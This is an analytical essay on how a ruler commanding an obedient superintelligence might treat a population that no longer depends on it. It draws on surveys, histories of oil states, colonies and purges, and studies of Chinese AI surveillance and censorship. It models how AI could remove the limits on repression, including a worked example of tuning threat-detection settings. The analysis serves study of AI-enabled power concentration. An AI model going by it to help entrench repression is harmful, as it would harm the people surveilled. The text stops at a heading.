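Besides fear and greed, some people have another motive for harming others: they believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Neither safety nor wealth would remove that belief. For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus, Harris and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about extreme punishment, and analysed the 1,084 who met their standards for careful answers.

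Respondents rated several statements, including one that if hell did not exist, "we should create it". They also said how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever. To count as a consistent supporter, a person had to agree with a statement, choose "Forever" for the length, and say that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserved it.

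About 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents and 10 to 14% of Americans met this test, depending on the statement. For the statement about creating hell, 11 to 14% of respondents met it in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia. People who agreed with that statement scored somewhat higher on sadism, but the correlation was only 0.25, so sadism explains little of the support. Agreement correlated slightly more strongly with some signs of fanaticism, such as insisting that society must always follow one's own principles.

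One reader doubted the Chinese answers because, in a table the researchers had published, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved endless pain. The researchers replied that this table included people who had failed the attention checks, and that in the filtered sample a quarter chose 10% or more. The reader answered that such a large drop suggested many Chinese respondents had answered carelessly, so even the filtered results might be less reliable for China than for the West.

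The researchers' best defence is that careless people would rarely pass a three-part test. Someone clicking at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven and choose "Forever" once in eleven, which gives a pass rate of about 4%. The researchers also found that the share of consistent supporters hardly changed when they removed all the filters. But this means the excluded people passed far more often than they would have by clicking at random. Either they were paying more attention than the checks suggested, or careless people tend to choose the high end of every scale.

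The comparison between countries is also weakened because Althaus and colleagues recruited their Chinese respondents through one website, Positly, but British and many American ones through another, Prolific. The two sites attract different people. Among Americans, 39% of those on Prolific were atheist or agnostic, against about 14% of those on Positly. Part of the gap between China and the West could therefore come from who uses each site.

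*Public Support for the Death Penalty in China* (Liu, 2020) reports less alarming views on punishment from a much larger survey. In a nationally representative sample of 31,664 people, 68% supported the death penalty, a smaller share than in some other East Asian jurisdictions. But support was stronger among elites than among ordinary people, and an autocrat's views are likely to be closer to those of the elite. Supporting execution is still very different from wanting anyone to suffer forever.

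The survey does not show that one person in seven would build a hell if given the means. Many respondents may have read the statements quickly and meant only that they hate evil people, and nobody suffers as a result of a survey answer. Althaus and colleagues point out that a powerful AI could remove this gap between saying and doing, because it would carry out whatever a ruler said he wanted. A ruler who gave such an order in anger could cancel it the next day, unless he had also told the AI to ignore him if he changed his mind.

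## What history shows about rulers who did not need their subjects

Leaders in laboratory experiments control a few dollars for an hour or two, while rulers in history have controlled other people's food, land and lives for decades. Some of these rulers needed little from their subjects, but they all still needed some people. An oil monarch needs officers, for example, and a colonial king wanted labour. Each case therefore only partly resembles an autocrat with a superintelligence.

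### Living on oil

A state funded by oil is the closest precedent so far for one funded by the work of machines. A small workforce produces most of the income, which goes straight to the treasury. But the ruler still needs human soldiers and police, and a small oil state usually needs a foreign protector too.

Rulers who did not need their subjects have treated them in very different ways. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have given their citizens free schooling, free health care, cheap fuel and secure government jobs. Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since a coup in 1979. Companies found large oil fields there in the 1990s, but little of the oil money reached ordinary people. The figures below are approximate and describe the early 2020s.

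| | Income per head | Life expectancy | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | Citizens' share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $80,000 | 81 | 5 | 12% |
| United Arab Emirates | $50,000 | 81 | 6 | 12% |
| Kuwait | $35,000 | 81 | 9 | 30% |
| Equatorial Guinea | $7,000 | 62 | 75 | over 80% |

Equatorial Guinea's income has fallen as its oil wells run down, but its people did badly even during the boom. Around 2010, when income per head was at least $15,000, about one child in ten died before age five. The share was lower in Ghana, where income was about a tenth as high. Human Rights Watch found that Obiang's government spent only 2 to 3% of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011.

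The Gulf figures understate how much those rulers could give each citizen, because most residents are foreigners. If Qatar divided its whole output among its citizens, each would get more than $600,000 a year.

Sharing oil wealth was cheaper for rulers with few subjects, but that cannot fully explain why some shared it, because Kuwait has more citizens today than Equatorial Guinea had people when its boom began. Events before the oil probably mattered more. Kuwait's ruling family had long depended on pearl merchants for loans and taxes, and in 1938 the merchants forced it to accept a short-lived elected council. The political scientist Jill Crystal has argued that oil later let the family pay the merchants to stay out of politics. In Equatorial Guinea, Obiang faced no such group. He had overthrown his uncle, Francisco Macías, whose terror had killed or driven out perhaps a third of the population.

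Danger also played a part in how Kuwait's rulers treated their subjects. Iraq claimed Kuwait in 1961, and the next year Kuwait adopted a constitution with an elected assembly. In January 2011, as revolt spread in Tunisia, the emir announced a gift of about $3,500 to every citizen and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark national anniversaries. Goodwill or family pride may also have motivated these rulers, but a ruler with robot police would have only those motives left.

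Sharing has also proved easier to reverse than it seemed. In 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the national assembly for up to four years, and the government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship and the claim to benefits that came with it.

### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

The political scientist Michael Ross has made the best-known case that oil wealth makes autocracy more likely. According to Brookings' *Book Review* of his *The Oil Curse*, developing countries with and without oil were about equally likely to be autocracies until 1980, but those rich in oil are now 50% more likely to be. The timing fits, because many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s, so the income began to reach rulers directly. Ross also found that since the early 1990s oil producers have been about 50% more likely than other countries to have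 civil wars, so oil income evidently does not make every ruler safe.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that hundreds of books and articles have followed Ross's first study, many of them also blaming oil for weak bureaucracies and slow growth. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that the oil producers Norway, Canada and Denmark are stable democracies, and cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Dunning argues that oil money let governments help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich had less reason to fear elections.

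Machine income could calm the rich in the same way, which is one of the few hopeful ideas in this literature. But Latin American elites kept their land and firms after elections, whereas a ruler who let voters choose who commanded a superintelligence would give up the source of both his wealth and his safety.

Windfalls do not seem to make autocrats govern better. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) tested whether the fastest-growing autocracies were oil exporters benefiting from high prices. When the price was $12.40 a barrel higher, an autocracy that exported a lot of oil was about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the fast growers. The result is fragile, since it disappears when the analysis includes even the smallest exporters, and it concerns growth, not how rulers divided the money.

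### People outside the circle

Being useful to a ruler does not guarantee good treatment. The Gulf states need their migrant workers, who build the towers, drive the taxis and nurse the sick, but give them far less than citizens, whose work the state hardly needs. Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, an employer could stop a worker from changing jobs and, in Qatar, from leaving the country. Before hosting the 2022 World Cup, and under heavy foreign criticism, Qatar removed most of these powers and set a minimum wage of about $275 a month.

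Leverage explains some of this. A ruler needs migrant bricklayers, but he can deport any one of them and hire another, whereas citizens are harder to expel and might back a rival prince. Most migrants also came because the pay was better than at home, so many gained from the arrangement even though they had no say in it.

Kuwait's stateless residents, the Bidoon, are harder to explain in this way. Many descend from desert families who failed to register when the state drew up its list of citizens around 1960. There are about 100,000 Bidoon and some 1.5 million citizens, so giving the Bidoon full benefits would raise the number of recipients by about 7%. Kuwait is one of the world's richest states, yet it has declined to do this for more than 60 years. Herd predicts that rulers will readily be generous when it costs them little, but in this case the low cost mattered less than whether the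 rulers counted the Bidoon as their own people.

A ruler whose machines did all the work would not need migrants and might send them home. His own citizens would have nowhere else to go, and their prospects would depend on whose interests he chose to serve and whether he later changed his mind.

### Leopold, the serf owners and the American frontier

cousin_it's main historical example is King Leopold II. In Belgium, Leopold was a constitutional monarch who could do little without ministers and parliament. In the Congo Free State, which he ruled as a personal possession from 1885 to 1908, nobody could overrule him. His agents forced villagers to gather wild rubber and held women hostage until the men met their quotas. Soldiers cut off hands. Nobody had taken a census, so the death toll is uncertain. The writer Adam Hochschild puts the fall in population at about 10 million, roughly half,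 while some historians think this too high.

Herd's reply, that Leopold was after rubber, explains why he used force, but not why he could use it in the Congo and not in Belgium. It also doesn't account for how Leopold behaved once he was rich. The colony had nearly bankrupted him before rubber prices rose in the 1890s. When the profits came, he spent them on palaces and monuments, and his agents kept forcing villagers to collect rubber. The worst abuses declined after a campaign in Britain and America led the Belgian parliament to take the colony from him. Wild rubber was also running out by then, which explains part of the decline, and forced labour continued for decades.

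The Congolese had little power, but Leopold II needed their labor to collect rubber. If machines could have tapped the vines, he would have had no reason to take hostages, but also no reason to keep the Congolese alive.

Russian serfdom supports Herd's argument better. He holds that landlords mistreated serfs mainly for income and were seldom sadists. Catherine the Great took up the case of the most notorious exception, Darya Saltykova, who was found guilty of killing 38 of her serfs and confined for the rest of her life. But Catherine also banned serfs from petitioning the crown against their owners, so other cruelties may have left no record. Some owners also wanted more than income. Well over a million serfs worked in their masters' houses in the 1850s, and the grandest nobles kept serf orchestras and theatres. A ruler who liked being served by people would not see robots as a full substitute.

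Serfdom in Russia ended because the state wanted it to. Russia had lost the Crimean War with an army of conscripted peasants, and Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. That fits von Knebel's view that rulers conceded rights when they needed soldiers. The economists Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that emancipation raised farm productivity and improved peasants' nutrition. Serfdom had therefore made the country poorer, but landlords defended it because most of the losses fell on other people.

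Native Americans are the closest example in the debate to a population that a state did not need. The historian Richard White's *The Middle Ground* describes how French and British officials around the Great Lakes once wanted their furs and their help against each other, and so gave presents, settled disputes by compromise and respected local customs. After 1815 the United States had no European rival left in the region, and it wanted land. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. The army drove 16,000 Cherokee west, although the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour, and about 4,000 are thought to have died. In California the Native population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 within a generation of the American conquest, partly because the state paid militias to hunt people down.

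Herd can point out that settlers wanted something these people had. A ruler with a superintelligence might want land too, at least for a while. But what happened after the conquest is harder to reconcile with his view. By the 1880s the tribes were no threat and had lost most of what settlers wanted. The government, a democracy in which they had no vote, then sent their children to boarding schools that punished them for speaking their own languages. Many of the reformers behind the schools thought they were being kind, like the well-meaning ruler cousin_it warns about. In 2024 the Interior Department reported that at least 973 children had died in the schools.

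### Error and indifference in famines

cousin_it says that regular famines killed many millions in India under British rule and stopped at once with independence. The claim is nearly right. After a famine killed millions in the late 1870s, the colonial government drew up relief codes in the early 1880s. Millions more died in the 1890s, but the government then revised the codes, and India had no famine on that scale between 1908 and 1943. Even officials whom Indians could not vote out were able to learn.

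About 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The government provided cheap rice to workers in Calcutta's war industries because it needed the factories to keep running, while labourers in the countryside starved.

Since independence India has had severe droughts but no famine comparable to Bengal's. The economist Amartya Sen credits elections and a free press, which make a famine dangerous for the politicians in charge. In Maharashtra in 1973, public works gave paid jobs to nearly 5 million people at the peak of a drought. But Sen and Jean Drèze also calculated that in the mid-1980s India lost nearly 4 million more people a year than it would have at China's death rate. Voters and newspapers punished governments for sudden mass starvation much more reliably than for ordinary hunger. China's communist state, which held no competitive elections, had done better on ordinary hunger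 and disease, and Besley and Kudamatsu class it as a success in both health and education.

The same Chinese state presided over the worst famine on record. Estimates of deaths in the Great Leap Forward, from 1958 to 1962, range from about 15 million to more than 45 million. Much of the evidence supports Herd's view that such famines came more from ignorance and incompetence than from malice. Local officials reported impossible harvests, the state set grain quotas based on those reports, and villages had to hand over food they needed to live. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared concluded that China produced enough food in 1959 to prevent mass death, but that rigid procurement left too little in the villages.

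Mao's ignorance does not explain why the Great Leap famine lasted so long. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, tried to tell him what was happening in a letter criticising the Great Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared his doubts. Deaths peaked the following year. China exported about 4 million tonnes of grain in 1959, enough to feed 16 million people for a year at 250 kilograms each, and the state protected city rations at the expense of the villages. Mao probably did not want anyone to starve, but he ranked industrial targets, exports and his own authority above the villagers' lives.

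A superintelligence would have counted the harvest correctly. If Mao had asked it how many people would die, the famine might have ended in 1959 or never begun. But he might not have changed course, since Peng Dehuai had already given him a good reason to do so.

### How much the ruler's own wishes matter

Individual cases can mislead, so economists have looked for a general test of whether it matters who rules. Countries often change leaders because the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the economy. It compares growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

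Growth changed much more around these deaths than at other times. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better, meaning better than about five in six leaders, raised growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Among autocrats it raised growth by 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50% richer after 20 years. Jones and Olken detected no effect for leaders of democracies. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash.

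The effect was strongest where autocrats had no party or legislature to restrain them. It was absent in the poorest countries, perhaps because a weak state cannot carry out its leader's wishes, good or bad. An obedient superintelligence would remove both the restraints and the weakness, so if the pattern held, the ruler's character would matter more to the population than it ever has.

Jones and Olken also looked for signs that leaders get better or worse over time. Neither a leader's age nor his years in office predicted how growth would change when he died. This supports neither the saying that power corrupts nor Herd's hope that it improves people, though no leader in the data had the security Herd has in mind.

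The method shows that leaders matter in general, but, as *Leader Value Added* explains, it does not show how much a particular leader contributed. It also does not show whether good autocrats are as common as bad ones. Rizio and Skali (2020) examined that question in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, which covers 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats with better growth than average appeared only as often as chance would predict, while those with worse growth appeared significantly more often than chance. Most of the good ones had inherited an economy that was already growing, whereas growth did fall when the bad ones took power.

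This is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a benevolent autocrat, but growth figures reflect both what a ruler wants and what he is able to do. A superintelligence would supply the ability. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, one of Rizio and Skali's examples, built up a fortune of about $5 billion while average income more than halved. If machines had multiplied Zaire's output a thousandfold, he could have stolen the same sum with hardly anyone noticing, or he might have stolen a thousand times as much.

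### Autocracies that performed well

Some autocracies have served their people very well. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, using records going back to 1789, finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Besley and Kudamatsu looked for what successful autocracies had in common. They identified autocracies whose growth was in the top fifth of all regimes, including democracies, and made similar lists for health and schooling.

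One explanation for why some autocracies grew fast is that insiders could remove a bad leader. Politburo members will do so only if they expect to keep their own positions afterwards. In China, the Politburo eased out Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, and the party stayed in charge. The fast-growing autocracies had a 13% chance of changing leader in any year, compared with 7% for other autocracies.

Romania's communist regime served its people better while senior officials could still challenge the leader. It performed well on growth, health and schooling for nearly three decades, and in 1956 two members of the Politburo openly challenged the leader. Nicolae Ceaușescu then concentrated power in himself and made his wife second in the party. In the 1980s, no colleague could stop him from exporting food to pay off foreign debts while Romanians queued for rationed bread.

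Other cases, such as Franco's Spain, fit badly. Spanish law let General Franco rule until his death, and no insider seriously challenged him. Yet in 1957 he put two technocrats in charge of economic ministries and then accepted their plan to open up the economy, although it went against his beliefs. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that he may simply have been a good policymaker, or that strikes and student protests pushed him. He is perhaps Herd's best example, a secure dictator who took good advice he did not like, though he had won that security by executing tens of thousands of opponents.

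Changes of leader are only correlated with success, and the correlation does not extend to health or schooling. Besley and Kudamatsu think insiders may care less about these because they can pay for private doctors and schools. If so, even a junta that kept joint control of a superintelligence might hold its chairman to account for its own interests but not for the state of public clinics.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates autocracies in which one person or a tiny group holds power from those with working parties, legislatures or military hierarchies. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in autocracies with such institutions and 1.4% under personal rule. By one of the paper's six measures of personal rule, personalist regimes also had fewer children in school and more child deaths. But the measures often classify the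 same regime differently, and only some show slower growth under personal rule.

Where personal rule does leave a country worse off, a superintelligence might remove part of the harm. Personal rulers attract less private investment because owners fear confiscation, and a state that used machines to invest would not need private owners. A superintelligence would not necessarily prevent child deaths, because vaccines were already cheap and the rulers who failed to provide them would still have to decide to do so.

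### Insiders under personal rule

Geddes and colleagues study how some dictators gather power at the expense of the rest of the elite. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* lists several visible steps that researchers can use to track this process, including a ruler's personal control over the security services and senior appointments, his own paramilitary force, and promotion based only on loyalty. It adds that purges often follow failed coups.

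Muammar Qaddafi took all these steps, and he also had oil money. He seized Libya in 1969 with a few allies and, according to Majalla's *Paths to Power*, 48 rounds of ammunition. A council of twelve officers then ruled the country. Some of them tried to overthrow him in 1975, and afterwards only he and four others remained on the council. The men he feared lost everything. He no longer had much to fear from the remaining four, who became something like courtiers, and three of them kept their rank and comforts until the regime fell in 2011.

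Stalin's purges of 1937 and 1938 are the extreme case. Of the 139 members and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934, Stalin had 98 shot. Three of the army's five marshals also died in the purges. By then Stalin had beaten every rival and controlled the secret police, and historians who have worked in the Soviet archives have found no serious plot against him. This fits Sudduth's argument that rulers purge when a coup would probably fail, but it does not explain why Stalin wanted to purge. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and feared that hidden enemies would rise against him when it came.

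Stalin was therefore safe enough to kill his colleagues but still feared them so much that he thought it necessary. Herd's remedy for such a ruler is an adviser that knows the truth and tells it. Stalin's police instead tortured prisoners until they confessed to conspiracies that did not exist. A superintelligence could have told him that the marshals were loyal, but he distrusted nearly everyone and might not have believed it. It also could not have guaranteed that they would stay loyal.

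Being harmless has not reliably protected ordinary people from a frightened ruler. Stalin's terror also killed people outside the elite. The police recorded about 680,000 executions in those two years, and more than nine in ten came from mass operations against groups such as former kulaks (better-off peasants), ex-prisoners, Poles and Germans. Moscow sent each region a quota. Almost none of these people could have threatened Stalin, and he still needed farmhands and factory workers. Since the Berlin Wall fell, dictatorships have carried out nearly 85% of mass killings by governments, Geddes and colleagues report.

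After 1938 Stalin killed far fewer people at the top, and most of his 1939 inner circle outlived him. Insiders whom he feared less had a better chance of surviving, but they never became secure. He had his chief economic planner shot in 1950, and he sent the wife of his foreign minister, Molotov, to internal exile while Molotov stayed in the leadership.

The position of Stalin's inner circle changed only when he died in March 1953. Within weeks his successors released more than a million prisoners. They shot Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief they all feared, and then stopped killing one another. When they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, they gave him a pension and a country house. They could do all this because the police and the army had to choose whom to obey once Stalin was dead. A superintelligence could have kept following Stalin's standing orders instead of choosing a new leader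 to obey.

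## What AI has done so far in existing autocracies

Stalin feared hidden enemies, and his police filled their arrest quotas largely with people who were no danger to him. Autocrats today have cameras, databases and software to help them identify who is a threat. Chinese police forces acquired these tools at different times, so researchers can compare places that had them with places that didn't yet.

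### Surveillance and the welfare budget

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a ruler who knows that many citizens are discontented but not which of them are dangerous. A few radicals would organise a protest, and a much larger number of moderates might join it. Without knowing who the radicals are, the ruler can spend money on welfare to keep the moderates at home, which political scientists call co-optation. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them may be cheaper.

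Suppose a county has 10,000 discontented residents, of whom 100 are radicals. Enough welfare to keep the moderates quiet costs 10 million yuan a year, and jailing one person costs 50,000. Without a list of the radicals, the police would have to jail all 10,000 residents at a cost of 500 million, so welfare is cheaper. With a list, they can jail only the radicals for 5 million, half the cost of welfare.

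Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that China's police ministry proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population registers to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. About 40 of China's 320 or so prefectures, the level of government above the county, had finished this phase by 2005. Xu compared budget changes in those prefectures' counties with changes in other counties, using records from about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007.

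Counties with the finished system spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. For every extra 100 yuan they spent on security, they spent about 107 less on welfare and 34 less on farming. Their welfare budgets still grew, but more slowly than elsewhere. Because the shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, Xu doubts that the welfare money simply went to the police. County officials could spend what they saved on large development projects and other things that helped their careers.

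The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Chinese police arrested an average of about 13 political activists a year per 100 counties, and the cameras raised that by about 10. By 2017, the difference between pilot counties and others had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

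The evidence on arrests and security spending is stronger than the evidence on welfare. Xu had only two years of budgets after the first phase ended. Xu used a ministry award for good work to identify the prefectures that had finished that phase, but the award might also have gone to police forces that were expanding anyway. In the counties with cameras, hospital beds fell 2.4% behind, but welfare homes and school enrolment did not clearly change. Xu also treats lower harvests of grain, cotton and oil crops as a sign of reduced co-optation, though harvests can fall behind for many reasons unrelated to politics.

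Still, the results fit the theory that rulers can partly replace generosity with control. They also suggest a limit, because education spending did not fall. China's rulers needed educated workers whether or not they could identify every radical, but a ruler with a superintelligence would not need those workers.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether facial recognition helps a regime prevent protests. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

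When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter, local police bought 0.2 standard deviations more of this AI in the next. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer new officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest also buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects how much people protest and which the police can't control. They identified the weather conditions that usually go with unrest, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest in prefectures that already had a lot of police AI.

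In China, a one-standard-deviation increase in past police purchases of AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. That estimate is rough, and the true figure could be anything from almost nothing to about a half. Where the police had also bought cameras, the same increase in both together reduced the effect by about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no clear difference, so the explanation is probably not that places with AI were better run in general. Beraja and colleagues also stress that AI is not yet the main source of China's political stability.

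Protest is one of the few kinds of leverage open to people whose employer has stolen their wages or whose local government has taken their land, and they lost some of that leverage, though a shopkeeper might welcome quieter streets.

### Who profited

Companies benefited most clearly. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting. Some of the new software was for shops and other private customers, so part of the benefit reached ordinary people. Rival firms without contracts did not seem to suffer.

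The Chinese Communist Party also hires companies to watch public opinion online, according to the Journal of Democracy's summary of *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026). The owners of these companies have grown rich by serving the state, like the new elite that Kaire describes. But Beraja and colleagues point out that even China's most successful entrepreneurs have no firm protection if the ruler turns against them.

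Both studies took place in one country, with an unusually capable state and a large domestic AI industry. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites research showing that 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, but we can't tell from purchases alone whether protest or welfare spending fell. Xu mentions one case from another country, which didn't involve AI. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela compiled a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and circulated it within the bureaucracy. Those voters' earnings then fell by 5%.

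The tools in these studies were also narrow. The first phase of the Golden Shield consisted mostly of databases and identity checks, and face-matching software cannot run a ministry or farm a field. China's rulers needed workers, taxpayers and police throughout. The studies therefore measure the effects of a ruler learning more about people he depends on, and nobody has measured the effects of ending that dependence.

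### What frightened people don't say

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, reject the common assumption that AI simply favours autocracies. One reason to doubt this assumption is that repression damages the data AI learns from, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Frightened people keep quiet or use coded language, so censorship software has few examples to learn from of what they would say if they dared.

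In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes how Yang tested the effect of repression on censorship AI. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity. He found that censorship AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when the regime needs it most. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved accuracy. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there wrote things that people on Weibo did not.

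The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law thinks foreign posts are only a partial remedy, because the coded language used on Weibo differs from how people write on Twitter (*China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, 2026). Human censors still make the final decision in doubtful cases. When protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, the software had no forbidden words to detect.

But the system works quickly once censors know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150, and Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of the exchange. One man's private WeChat message joking about immortality never reached his colleague.

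A superintelligence could understand what a blank sheet of paper meant without thousands of examples, as any well-informed passer-by could. It could also draw on people's movements, purchases and conversations, but it still could not know an opinion that someone had never revealed in any way. People might confide in a pollster they trusted, but they would have little reason to trust one that worked for the ruler.

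This remaining ignorance would hardly endanger a ruler whose robots could defeat any uprising. One reader of Farrell's post doubted that it endangers the Party even now, because the Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of informers and local officials' reports. But a well-meaning ruler's ignorance could still harm the population. If villagers are afraid to tell him how much they dislike the tower blocks he has moved them into, he may build more.

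### How many innocents to punish

A ruler who uses software to predict who is dangerous must choose how much evidence is enough to flag someone. If he flags people on slight evidence, he punishes many innocents and makes new enemies, but if he waits for strong evidence, he misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

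Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system for detecting them can flag mostly innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten, but it also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

The ruler could demand stronger evidence. Suppose a middle setting catches seven of the ten opponents and flags 1,000 innocents, and a cautious one catches three and flags ten innocents. If each missed opponent does him 500 units of harm, the best setting depends on how much punishing an innocent person harms him, through lost work and angry relatives.

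| Setting | Opponents caught | Innocents flagged | Ruler's cost if each innocent costs 1 | Ruler's cost if each innocent costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 150 |
| Middle | 7 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,510 |
| Cautious | 3 | 10 | 3,510 | 3,500 |

A ruler who needs people's work and fears their anger chooses the software's middle setting. If machines do the work and no crowd can threaten him, harming innocent people has almost no downside for him, and the harsh setting serves him best even though the software has not improved.

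Missing an opponent would also do such a ruler less harm, and if that harm became small enough he might not bother to arrest anyone. What happens to innocent people would depend on whether that harm shrank faster than the harm to him from punishing them. Machines would directly reduce the harm to him from punishing innocent people, while a ruler's fear of opponents can outlast the danger they pose, as Stalin's did.

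The number of false alarms depends on how often the system makes mistakes, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten million, instead of one in a hundred, would probably flag no innocent people in a population of a million.

A superintelligence could also check its own alarms, which people have to do today. If each of the 10,000 alarms took an officer a day to investigate, the work would keep about 45 officers busy for a year. Suppose a machine instead ran two further checks, each also 99% accurate, and the errors in all three checks were independent. Only about one innocent person would remain under suspicion, and the machine would still catch an average of 9.7 of the ten opponents.

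Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they argue that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. A superintelligence might keep up with new slang and new routes through the city, but some people do not yet know that they will become opponents. In November 2022 a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people, and crowds in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres away, protested against the lockdown rules they blamed for the deaths. Nobody could have listed those protesters a month earlier. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan began cycling 65 kilometres at night to Kaifeng. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, notes that the authorities had watched the rides with drones and cameras for weeks, yet the size of the crowds still shocked them.

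Even a superintelligence would face some of this uncertainty. But it could respond to a new crowd within minutes, so a ruler with enough robots would have less need to predict protests or give way to them. During the pandemic, China's health-code apps assigned people a colour that decided whether they could travel. Some people's codes turned red without explanation or any real chance to appeal, and in 2022 local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. After the November protests, and under growing economic strain, the government lifted most of its restrictions within weeks. It detained some of the protesters, but the rest of the population regained its freedom to travel.

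### The officer at the door

A ruler who has identified an opponent still needs other people to act against him. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian argues that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out a regime's orders can shirk, defect or disobey.

In Iran, AI surveillance did not prevent an uprising, and the regime still needed men who were willing to shoot protesters. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, but many women still refused to wear them. In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, and write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

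China's police also rely on people. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who thinks millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have done more to suppress dissent than cameras or AI. Officers still inspect internet cafés and visit dissidents, Tibetans and Uyghurs. Police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone.

Authorities can already punish dissidents without sending an officer, for example by invalidating a train ticket or preventing a connected car from starting. Weber expects robots to make arrests eventually, and imagines a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to the police station. In March 2025 police in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot that works with drones and driverless cars.

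Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, sees the ruler's position as stronger than Lian does, and counts help with disloyal subordinates among the main advantages AI offers autocrats. The fall in police hiring that Beraja and colleagues found fits his view, since a ruler with fewer officers has fewer people to keep loyal. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) adds that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. But Law is not sure that the total cost has fallen. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on public security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion.

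Lian and Feldstein may both be right for a time. Suppose a city replaces 900 of its 1,000 police officers with machines. The ruler has fewer officers to pay and watch, but each of the remaining 100 matters more because a few of them could switch the machines off. Those few officers could demand high pay or refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and their refusal would disable most of the force.

A superintelligence with enough obedient robots would remove this problem, along with the guardianship dilemma that rulers face with their armies. This is probably the limit on repression whose loss would hurt the population most, because an officer who refuses to shoot can stop repression, while bad data and false alarms only make it clumsy.

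### False beliefs at the top

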